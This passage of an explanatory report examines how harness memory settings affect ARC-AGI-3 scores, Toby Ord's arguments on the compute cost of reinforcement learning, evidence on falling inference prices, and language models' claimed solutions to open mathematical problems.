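The two best-known figures come from different effort settings. When the runs with and without the adapter use the same setting, the adapter adds 36 points at max effort and 45 at high effort. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the small differences among the adapter scores may be due to chance. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI's draft announcement gave Astra 98.6%, which matches the run at max effort. The published version gave the higher figure.

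Many news reports, including TNW's at first, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol had used ARC Prize's harness, so the fair comparison is between its 7.8% and Astra's 62.7% with the same harness.

### What the two harnesses remember

Each move in a game is a separate request to the model, which has no information about the game except what the software sends with that request. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets a model save notes for the rest of the game. Anything the model works out in its private chain of thought but doesn't write down is lost.

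The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that outsiders cannot read. When the record grows too long, the adapter replaces older material with a summary, a process called compaction.

Suppose a model infers on its third move that two blocks move in mirror image. The adapter keeps that reasoning available on the fourth move. Under the Standard harness, the model must infer the pattern again unless it wrote it down, and it must choose what to note before seeing what the next level requires.

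OpenAI had examined the same problem in July, using GPT-5.6 Sol. At that time, the official harness showed the model its past moves with brief notes but discarded its reasoning after every action. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

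TNW also reports that, on the 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. This explains how the better result could also cost less.

TNW also reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none, and concludes that the scaffold mattered more than the reasoning. But a model with reasoning switched off should have little private reasoning to preserve. Either Astra reasoned in its visible replies, or a fuller record of the game was enough to produce the score. Nobody has yet published a test on Astra that separates the effect of retained reasoning from that of compaction.

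### Is memory part of the solver?

OpenAI argues that no benchmark measures a model alone. It trains its models to reason privately before each action and to keep that reasoning, and deploys them the same way in its products. So a harness that discards the reasoning tests the models under conditions that never occur in ordinary use.

This argument gets some support from ARC Prize's own principle that people and machines should face the same procedure, so that no test-taker has an advantage. A person playing one of the games remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. Deleting a model's thoughts after every move is more like testing a person with amnesia who may keep a notebook.

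ARC Prize argues for a plain harness because it wants to measure the model's intelligence, and a harness designed for a task contains some of its designer's intelligence. An ordinary person can play without special equipment, so in ARC Prize's view a fully general system should be able to as well. If the system needs a better way of keeping notes, it should be able to devise one.

Fairness aside, there are also reasons to use the Standard harness. Choosing what to remember is part of solving a long problem, and Astra could write down anything, so its score of 62.7% may mean that it is worse at choosing what to record than at working out rules. A common harness also lets outsiders compare companies, while each adapter contains features that one company designed.

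In July, Chollet mostly accepted OpenAI's point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He allowed general settings that a company offers to all its customers and did not develop for the test. He said that letting companies use different settings makes comparisons less equal, but he considered this acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reports the settings and costs. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses.

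The two OpenAI models give a rough idea of how much the memory settings contribute. Astra's figures here are for max effort.

| | ARC Prize's harness | Retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% (semi-private), 13.3% (public) | 38.3% (public) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% (semi-private) | 98.6% (semi-private) |

Moving from Sol to Astra in ARC Prize's harness adds 55 points, and the memory settings then add another 36. In the reverse order, the memory settings add about 25 points and the better model about 60. No single division is correct, because a stronger model makes better use of its memory and has less room left to improve. Most of the gain comes from the model in either order.

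This calculation mixes two sets of games. ARC Prize says the public games are harder and expects higher scores on the semi-private ones, which would mean the table understates Sol's performance. Yet in ARC Prize's harness, Sol scored higher on the public games. Chance could explain that, or Sol may have had some familiarity with the public games, which anyone can download.

### Where knowledge of the task gets in

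Retained reasoning and compaction contain no information about ARC's games, so both are allowed under Chollet's distinction. OpenAI built them for long conversations and programming jobs, and they would work the same way if the games had different rules.

At the other extreme, researchers at Duke University built a harness for a small set of public games. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with it on a game the harness suited and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Without the harness, it scored 0% on both. The harness therefore supplied something the model lacked for the first game, but did not help it on the unfamiliar one.

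Scaffolds that make general assumptions about how to solve such games fall between these two. One is The Duck, an agent from Tufa Labs that won the first milestone prize in ARC Prize's version 3 competition, for a round that ended on 30 June 2026. It converts the state of the game into Python variables, and a small language model writes and runs code to examine them before each move. The scaffold doesn't need to include the rules of any game, but its designers decided that the model should treat every game as a programming problem, and that decision is a useful part of the solution.

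Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims that with its general-purpose harness, Claude Opus 5 completed every level and scored 99.95%. It compares this with the model's official score of 30.16%. Only ARC Prize can run the semi-private games, so outside teams normally measure scores on the public ones. The result suggests that ARC Prize's harness also lowers Opus 5's score a great deal, but it is weaker evidence than Astra's score on unpublished games.

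A model can also learn about the task during training, which rules about harnesses can't prevent. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC Prize had published the format of version 3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic could have trained the model on similar puzzles, rewarding exploration and recovery from mistakes, without seeing the hidden games. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this.

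The Decoder compares the ARC result with results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles that Guanghan Ning built. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as Anthropic's Fable 5 and a rival company's Kimi K3, and its gain over its predecessor was much smaller than on ARC. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

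Ning says this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same type, though Witness can't show what Anthropic used. It also resembles the results in the last section, where models handled disguised versions of familiar planning problems but struggled with unfamiliar building blocks. Astra came out even later, so the same doubt applies to it, and no comparable test has resolved that doubt. In Chollet's terms, the model's developers already knew this kind of game by September 2026, even though the hidden games themselves are new to the model.

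ARC Prize interprets the two results more favourably. It attributes Opus 5's gain to stronger logical reasoning, noting that the model translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections. Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. On 96% of levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester. Training on similar games could have taught it to write down rules, but not what the rules of the hidden games were.

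### Small and symbolic solvers

Some systems do well on the earlier versions with almost none of a language model's training. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), from the technology company Cognizant, describes a 75-million-parameter transformer, about a thousandth the size of Chinchilla, trained only on ARC data. It solved about 76% of version 1's public evaluation tasks when allowed two answers to each. Training and testing together took a little over four hours on one H100 processor.

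A faster configuration solved about 44% in 17 minutes. If an H100 rents for $2.40 an hour, this run cost about 68 cents and the better result cost about $10. ARC Prize considers the public tasks in version 1 easier than the semi-private ones, so these scores are not directly comparable with o3's.

Cognizant's engineers designed the model around the puzzles. It tracks each cell's position in two dimensions, whereas a language model reads a grid as a line of text. They also multiplied the training data by adding altered copies of the examples. Recolouring or rotating both grids in a pair, for instance, gives another valid example.

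AlexNot, the program that Case and Danger built, searches for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. It uses no neural network. In the made-up puzzle, a program that lets cells fall reproduces both examples and is much shorter than a list of every cell's colour. A program that moves everything to the bottom row is also short, but gets the second example wrong. AlexNot weighs errors against length, and improves its candidates by an evolutionary search guided by hand-written pattern detectors.

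AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 tasks in version 2's public evaluation set, a score of 13.33%. Each task took 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and cost $0.000035. The winning entry of 2025 cost more than 5,000 times as much per task, but it solved a larger share of its tasks. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with that entry, the combined system scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard.

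These results make a high ARC score alone weaker evidence of general problem-solving. Cognizant's model can't write a sentence or prove a theorem, yet it scores on version 1 in the range that made o3 famous. Much of the credit belongs to the people who studied the format and built its structure into the system, as with ANALOGY in the 1960s. AlexNot's designers built in even more, including detectors for the basic ideas that ARC puzzles use.

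Specialised systems lose most of their advantage when the puzzles combine several rules. Cognizant's model scored about 76% on version 1 but 17% on version 2, where eight such models together reached only 22%. Opus 5's score fell from 97.5% to 90.4%. A language model's ARC score also means more than the same score from a puzzle-solving program, because the language model can do many other things with the same weights.

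Chollet's measure is how efficiently a system acquires skills. The small systems do better by that measure than their scores suggest, because they had very little experience to learn from. Opus 5 learned from a large part of what people have written and from an unknown number of practice problems. Its higher score shows greater skill, but the ARC results can't show whether it learned more efficiently than the small systems.

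### How Chollet's foundation reads the scores

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model "saturates" version 3. On the day of release, the ARC Prize foundation said it was not claiming that Astra had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Astra's game scores cover only a small part of that ability. TNW reports that the foundation's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

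This fits the purpose of the puzzles. According to Case and Danger, Chollet designed the original set to detect a minimal ability to handle new problems, not to prove that a system had the whole of human intelligence.

Still, the results count against the strong view, which eggsyntax attributed to Chollet in 2024, that language models succeed because almost every problem resembles one from their training. Even with the Standard harness and no tools or instructions, Astra worked out the rules of many games it had not seen. If training taught it how to explore an unfamiliar game and test a theory about it, that skill is more general than recalling a solution. ARC-AGI-3 can't measure how far the skill extends beyond small games with exact rules and a clear way to win.

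ARC Prize replaces its benchmark roughly once a year, partly because hidden tasks become less secret with use. Case and Danger expect ARC-AGI-4 to test open-ended innovation, but ARC Prize had released no official material about it when they wrote.

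## What reinforcement learning costs in compute

If a model's skill at unfamiliar games came from practice on similar ones, the company had to use compute for that practice, and may have to use more for the next kind of problem. Toby Ord, the philosopher who doubted the shape of OpenAI's perplexity curve, has argued that improving a language model through reinforcement learning takes a very large amount of compute. His two reasons are that a pass/fail reward carries little information and that OpenAI's scores rose slowly as the company increased its RL compute.

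### One bit per attempt

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. In pretraining, the text shows the model the correct next token at every position. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token could provide about 16 bits, but it provides less because a partly trained model already predicts much of the text. Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that about 3 bits per token remain for most of training. Hoffmann's scaling law gives Chinchilla an error of 1.94 in natural logarithms, or 2.8 bits, which is close to Ord's estimate.

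In RLVR, a verifier that reports only pass or fail supplies at most one bit per attempt, however long the attempt is. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable attempt length for models of o1's generation, and guesses 1 million for software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. These lengths give at most 0.0001 and 0.000001 bits per token, compared with about 3 bits per token in pretraining.

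An attempt yields a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds with probability *p*, the average information in the result is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

At a 50% success rate, each term is 0.5 and the total is 1 bit. At 1%, the terms are 0.01 × 6.64 and 0.99 × 0.0145, for a total of about 0.08 bits. An expected failure provides very little information, and successes provide much more but are too rare to make up for it.

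| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Tokens per bit, 10,000-token attempts | Tokens per bit, 1-million-token attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 10% | 0.47 | 21,000 | 2.1 million |
| 1% | 0.08 | 124,000 | 12.4 million |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 877,000 | 88 million |

The formula is symmetrical, so a model that succeeds 99% of the time also learns only 0.08 bits per attempt. Ord points out that training a model to be as reliable as many practical uses require therefore takes a lot of compute.

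The arithmetic is right, but it measures how much information the model receives, not how much that information improves it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, so its pass/fail rewards contained at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes, yet its accuracy on AIME rose fivefold. A bit that favours one method over another can change many answers if the model already has both methods. Sceptics likewise describe RLVR as selection among things the model could already do.

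Many of the bits in pretraining are of little use. In Hoffmann's fit, the floor *E* accounts for 1.69 of Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, so about seven-eighths of what the model receives is unpredictable detail, such as which of two synonyms a writer chose. Ord concedes a similar point, citing the exact wording of hasty comments on discussion boards. He also accepts that developers could supply more than one bit by giving credit for partial success, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from such scores.

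### Reading OpenAI's charts

Ord makes the second argument in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025). Reinforcement learning improves a model in two ways that are easy to confuse. It improves the model's responses at a given length, and it lets the model make use of much longer responses, which take more compute every time someone uses the model.

Ord compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably derived from 3.6. When both used the same number of tokens, 3.7 scored only slightly higher. Most of its advantage came from chains of thought about 30 times as long.

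To estimate how much compute further gains would require, Ord uses two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots AIME accuracy against RL compute, and the other against inference compute. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and cover about a hundredfold range. Over that range, inference compute raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Because the RL line is about half as steep, Ord concludes that RL needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute to produce the same gain. A gain that takes 100 times more inference compute would take 10,000 times more RL compute.

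Ord's 10,000 is a round number, and the published endpoints give somewhat lower figures. An increase of 33 points over two tenfold steps is 16.5 points per step, so a 60-point gain takes 3.6 steps, or about 4,300 times more compute. A later OpenAI chart, which covers the training of o1 and o3, shows a rise from 26% to 88% over four tenfold steps. At that rate, a 60-point gain takes about 7,400 times more compute.

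He then converts this into the size of step that separated GPT-2 from GPT-3, or GPT-3 from GPT-4:

1. Each of those steps used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before.
2. Two earlier studies estimate that matching 100 times more training compute takes about 1,000 times more inference compute, which is three tenfold steps.
3. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold steps as inference, so it needs six, or a millionfold increase.

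Companies could afford the first increases in RL compute because they had been using almost none. The table shows how total training compute changes if pretraining compute stays the same and RL compute grows tenfold with each row. In Ord's interpretation, each tenfold increase brings the same improvement, about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens.

| RL compute | Pretraining plus RL | Total compared with the row above |
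|---|---|---|
| 1% of pretraining | 1.01 | |
| 10% of pretraining | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| Equal to pretraining | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 times pretraining | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 times pretraining | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord estimates that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold by late 2025, at no more than twice the original cost of training. Another millionfold increase would be impossible in the foreseeable future. He gives the example of xAI's Grok 4, which was trained on 200,000 processors. xAI would have to replace each processor with five data centres of that size, then run them on five years' worth of the world's electricity. In the October 2025 version of *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord expected one more cheap jump in reasoning ability. In the November version, he allows for one or two.

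### How much weight the charts can bear

The millionfold figure is very sensitive to the slopes, because errors in them end up in an exponent. If each tenfold increase in inference compute corresponded to 1.5 tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute instead of two, the figure would be about 32,000. If the slopes were equal, it would be 1,000. The second step of the calculation is also rough, and one of the two studies behind it used board games.

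There are few charts to check the slopes against, and companies other than OpenAI seldom publish training curves. Ord notes that o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, which is what he would expect from ten times more RL compute. GPT-5 likewise matched o3's scores with about a third of the tokens, but OpenAI hadn't said how much RL compute GPT-5 used. Ord inferred another tenfold increase from the pattern he was testing, so this comparison adds little evidence. The models also differ in ways other than RL compute.

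The first argument doesn't fully explain the second. If reinforcement learning supplied a constant ten-thousandth of the information per unit of compute, its curve on a logarithmic chart would move to the right but keep the same slope. The slope flattens only if the information per unit of compute falls as training goes on.

Longer attempts could cause such a fall. DeepSeek's chart for R1-Zero shows response length growing roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. At that rate, total compute grows as the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more steps. If accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of steps, this alone halves the slope of accuracy against the logarithm of compute. Ord found the same factor of two between his charts. Keeping attempts short might recover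 some of the lost slope, although harder tasks usually need longer attempts.

Longer responses also bias the comparison in the other direction. If o1 wrote more as training progressed, part of the gain in the RL chart came from inference compute, and reinforcement learning by itself contributed even less than Ord supposes. The charts alone don't show how large either effect was.

### A controlled test of RL scaling

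Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied the question in controlled training runs. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, including 100,000 for a single run with an 8-billion-parameter model. They trained the model on about 52,000 mathematical problems, held out 1,000 others from the same collection for testing, and measured the average success rate over 16 attempts at each test problem.

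They fitted this curve to the results:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)ᴮ)

*R* is the success rate after an amount *C* of RL compute, and *R*₀ is the rate at the start. *A* is the ceiling the rate approaches with unlimited compute. *C*ₘ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. With a higher *B*, the model gets close to its ceiling with less compute. The table gives invented cases in which the model starts at 30% and reaches the halfway point after 5,000 GPU-hours.

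| GPU-hours | Ceiling 60%, *B* = 1 | Ceiling 60%, *B* = 2 | Ceiling 70%, *B* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35.0% | 31.2% | 36.7% |
| 5,000 | 45.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| 10,000 | 50.0% | 54.0% | 56.7% |
| 100,000 | 58.6% | 59.9% | 68.1% |

With ScaleRL, their best combination of methods, the researchers could predict the later results of a training run from its earlier ones. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run closely matched the second half. For a larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours also closely matched the results up to 45,000. ScaleRL's fitted ceiling was 61%, higher than those of several published methods, including DAPO and DeepSeek's GRPO.

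These are the main design choices they tested:

| Change | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Newer formulas for turning rewards into weight changes | Higher than with DAPO's formula | Higher |
| More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer | 52% to 61% | Not the main effect |
| Sending new weights at once to the processors that generate attempts | About the same | Much higher, because processors wait less |
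| Different ways of scaling advantages | About the same | About the same |
| Dropping problems once the model solves 90% of attempts | Higher | Higher |
| More problems in each update | Higher | Slower at first |
| Responses of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher | Slower at first |
| A larger model | Much higher | Beat the small model with a sixth of its RL compute |

Arithmetic precision matters because one program generates the attempts and another computes the updates, and small rounding differences lead them to compute different probabilities for the same token. Dividing the advantages by the standard deviation, the step in GRPO that others had criticised, made little difference.

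The division between the table's two columns is less clean than it looks. When Khatri and colleagues started from the full ScaleRL method and undid one choice at a time, most versions reached a similar ceiling and differed mainly in efficiency. For instance, going back to DAPO's formula lowered *B* from 2.01 to 1.77. Several safeguards evidently do the same job, so removing one does little harm. Based on three repeated runs, the margin of error for the ceiling is about two percentage points.

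This S-curve is more pessimistic than Ord's straight line in one respect, because past the halfway point each further tenfold increase in compute improves performance less than the last. But the ceiling applies to one model trained repeatedly on the same set of problems. A larger model or longer responses raised it, and new problems may do so too. The experiments therefore support Ord's view that increasing RL compute alone brings diminishing returns, but they weaken his use of OpenAI's early slopes to predict how much compute later methods will need.

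### RL's share of the training bill

How soon these requirements become a constraint depends on how much compute companies already use for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also report that OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

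xAI's launch video for Grok 4, from July 2025, included a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pretraining. That would make it half of the total. The chart had no detailed accounts behind it, and Ord could only guess in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were somewhat below that level but not far off.

In these figures from 2025, reinforcement learning's share of training compute rises quickly from a few percent to perhaps half, at least at one company. They don't establish the share for 2026 models. If it was already near half, further scaling can no longer add only a little to the total. The next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would multiply total training compute by 5.5, and each one after that by nearly ten. A company can still improve its methods or practice problems without using more compute, and Khatri's results show that such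 improvements can be large.

### Does the inference bill last?

Ord expected that, with RL scaling nearly exhausted, companies would have to rely on inference compute, which they pay for with every use. Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), accepts much of this. It agrees that when a model can already solve a task with enough inference compute, adding inference often seems more efficient than adding RL. It also agrees that tasks which become possible only after more RL tend to need long outputs.

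Epoch's main objection is that the cost of any given ability falls quickly. Developers can distil a large model's reasoning into a smaller one, newer models often need fewer tokens, and hardware and software get cheaper to run. On FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of very hard mathematical problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Its tokens cost more, so the total price fell only about threefold over the eight months, which is still equivalent to a fivefold fall per year.

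Epoch estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later. According to the reply, the evidence on RL scaling is thin, and ScaleRL's curve is more than twice as steep as GRPO's. Khatri used far less compute than OpenAI, so the comparison shows only that the slope can change with the method.

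### Conflicting prices

How fast the price of a completed task falls depends on how it is measured. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the number of tokens that models used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token. The benchmarks covered science questions, AIME-style mathematics and software repairs. From April 2024 to November 2025, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year among models that offered the best value at the time. They attribute about a threefold annual fall to algorithmic progress, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

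The price of running the best models rose over the same period, by a factor of 3 to 18 a year depending on the benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test, scores at a fixed price improved only about half as fast as scores overall, so roughly half of the apparent progress coincided with higher spending on inference. That share was much smaller in mathematics and software.

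Epoch's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given score fell even faster, by 13 times a year on five benchmarks. An OpenAI model from January 2025 reached 75% on GPQA Diamond at about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score at 0.04 cents per question. The cost falls fastest soon after a model first reaches a score, by 75 times a year, and the decline slows to 4.7 times a year after two years.

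In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated each model's capability from many benchmarks and measured how list prices changed for models of equal capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token fell by about 40% a year. For the price per completed task, three versions of the price index gave annual changes of +36%, +120% and −38%, all with margins of error that include zero. Zhu had claimed in an August version of the paper that the price per task fell, but withdrew the claim in the November 2026 revision.

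| | What the study follows | Annual change |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a given score, best-value models | Falls 5 to 10 times |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a given score | Falls 13 times |
| Zhu | List price per token, all models of equal capability | Falls 1.7 times |
| Zhu | Price per completed task | Unclear |

Zhu's result doesn't refute the others. It averages over models at every level of capability, while the other two studies follow a buyer who always switches to a better deal. Zhu also had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses, from the summer of 2026, and applied it to all earlier months. His task prices cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch's full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026).

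The price an informed buyer can get is more relevant to Ord's question, and it has fallen fast. But the evidence for this comes from benchmarks, and Epoch AI warns that distilled models do unusually well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere. The price of dependable work on unfamiliar problems may therefore have fallen less.

Using the best models costs more per task because they now complete longer tasks, according to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On tasks of the length they complete half the time, leading models cost roughly 3% of what a person would, and this share has not grown. Someone still has to find and redo the failed tasks, which adds to the total cost.

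### What a high price says about generality

Needing a lot of compute to learn counts against a system under Chollet's definition of intelligence, but not under a standard based on performance. Heavy compute use at inference limits how often people can use an ability, but an ability that takes little compute to use may still not extend to anything new.

Ord thinks that reinforcement learning will produce narrow abilities because it gives models little information to learn from. DeepMind's early systems became superhuman at single Atari games, but learning one game usually made it harder for them to learn another. In pretraining, models learned about thousands of subjects their developers never had in mind, and people kept discovering abilities in GPT-3 and GPT-4 that nobody had planned. Ord expects fewer such surprises as companies shift compute to reinforcement learning, because the gains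 will be concentrated in the mathematics and programming they choose to train on.

The near-zero scores of 2026 models in obscure programming languages fit that prediction. Yuan and colleagues' experiment counts against its strongest version, since practice at nesting string functions also helped a model play a number game. Khatri and colleagues found that transfer can depend on batch size, the number of problems used in each update. With small batches, the model kept improving on held-out problems from the training collection but stopped improving on other benchmarks. Larger batches prevented that stall.

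How far training transfers therefore matters more than its price. If practice in one field improves reasoning in many, a company can spread a very large training cost over all of them. Otherwise it has to pay for training in each field separately, and some will be too expensive. A project that takes a month and ends in a single verdict provides, as the software developer Steve Newman put it, "one bit of learning per month". Training a model directly on such projects would take more attempts than any company could afford, so a model that can do them will have to get most of the skill from shorter tasks or from pretraining.

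## New mathematics by language models

Open mathematical problems test whether skill learned on short tasks carries over to much longer ones. People have worked on some of them for decades, and no solution existed for a model to copy. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced solutions to hundreds of them, including the Riemann Hypothesis in November. What such a result shows about general problem-solving depends on the scaffold and budget the model had, who checked the proof, and whether the argument introduced a new concept or combined known tools. People posed all of the problems, so these results don't show that a model can find a good question.

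The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, was an easier test because the setters knew the answers. An unreleased OpenAI model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. It had no tools or internet access, and three former olympiad winners graded its written proofs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. OpenAI said it had not trained the model specifically for the olympiad, but did not disclose the cost per problem. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) notes that Google also reached gold, after giving its model good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints. The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content* (2025) describes how the start-up Harmonic had its model write proofs in Lean, a programming language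 that lets a computer check every step.

### A disproof step by step

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that a suitably scaled square grid comes close to the maximum. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal reasoning model had found arrangements that do much better. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the prompt as a straightforward query to a chatbot. Nine mathematicians checked the proof, according to the technology website Tech Jack Solutions. They included Thomas Bloom, who had documented mathematical errors by OpenAI the year before.

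Erdős's grid works because some whole numbers are the sum of two squares in several ways. For example, 65 is 1² + 8² and also 4² + 7². Swapping the two numbers in each pair and changing their signs gives 16 different steps of length √65 between grid points, so every point far enough from the edge has 16 neighbours at that distance. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes that distance 1.

The two ways of writing 65 come from its prime factors, 5 and 13. In the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *i* is the square root of −1, 5 splits into (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 into (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a step of the right length. (2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) is 4 + 7*i*, and (2 + *i*)(3 − 2*i*) is 8 − *i*. Each further prime that splits like this adds another choice between two factors, which doubles the number of neighbours:

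| Square of the distance | Prime factors | Neighbours per point |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 65 | 5 × 13 | 16 |
| 1,105 | 5 × 13 × 17 | 32 |
| 32,045 | 5 × 13 × 17 × 29 | 64 |
| 1,185,665 | 5 × 13 × 17 × 29 × 37 | 128 |

Each doubling of the number of neighbours requires a longer distance, and so a larger grid. Going from 64 neighbours to 128 takes about 37 times as many points, and later doublings multiply the number of points by even more because they use larger primes. The number of neighbours therefore grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*.

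OpenAI's model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems, according to the website Live in the Future. In a larger system, one small prime can split into many pairs of factors. Ten pairs offer up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, without larger primes. But larger number systems are usually more thinly spread, which can cancel the gain. Golod–Shafarevich theory, a tool from the 1960s, supplies an endless sequence of ever larger systems in which this thinning stays under control. *A Discovery by Accident?* (vzocca, 2026) reports that the number of unit distances grows like *n* to the power 1 + ε, where ε is a fixed positive number, which eventually exceeds the grid's count however small ε is.

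Every part of this argument existed before: Erdős had used a number system to build point sets, and number theorists had developed the theory of larger systems. The model combined the two. Hardly any geometer would have thought to do this, because the theory comes from a distant field. In Ai2's terms, this is mostly the second level of generalisation, combining separate skills. But the model also moved away from the grid, which had guided work on the problem for 80 years, and that is closer to the third level. The original question remains open because the true rate of growth is unknown.

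### Counting the failures

A list of solved problems can mislead if the company publishing it does not say how many others it tried. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to, or major progress on, ten problems that had seen no advance for at least a decade, at under $2,000 each. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, points out that OpenAI did not say how often it had spent $2,000 without getting a result. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, reports that people also worked with the same model to help write up the solutions.

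Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set is a list of 68 open problems chosen in advance, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours on each. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them in the official run, and this 3% success rate gives a very different impression from ten successes out of ten. If every attempt had used its full $300, the run would have cost $20,400, or $10,200 per solution, which is still cheap for an open problem.

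OpenAI's largest known effort went into the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Whether a smooth flow always stays smooth is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. In September OpenAI claimed that it does not always stay smooth, giving the example of a vortex that breaks down in finite time. Its agents took about 88 hours to find the argument and another 17 to formalize it in Lean, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. The effort reportedly used 10,000 AI systems in parallel and cost $15 million, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. The Clay Institute called the problem "apparently" solved, subject to examination.

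Mathematicians disagree about who deserves credit for it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on related fluid equations with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it began using its model on the Millennium problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. The article also reports that Alpöge's collaborator suggested the model may have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. Even if OpenAI is right, a rumour that a problem has been solved helps a company decide where to spend $15 million. Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution in November.

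### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. One lowers the exponent for matrix multiplication, which describes how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, from about 2.37 to 2.25. The result is not yet useful in practice, but large parts of computing rely on matrix multiplication.

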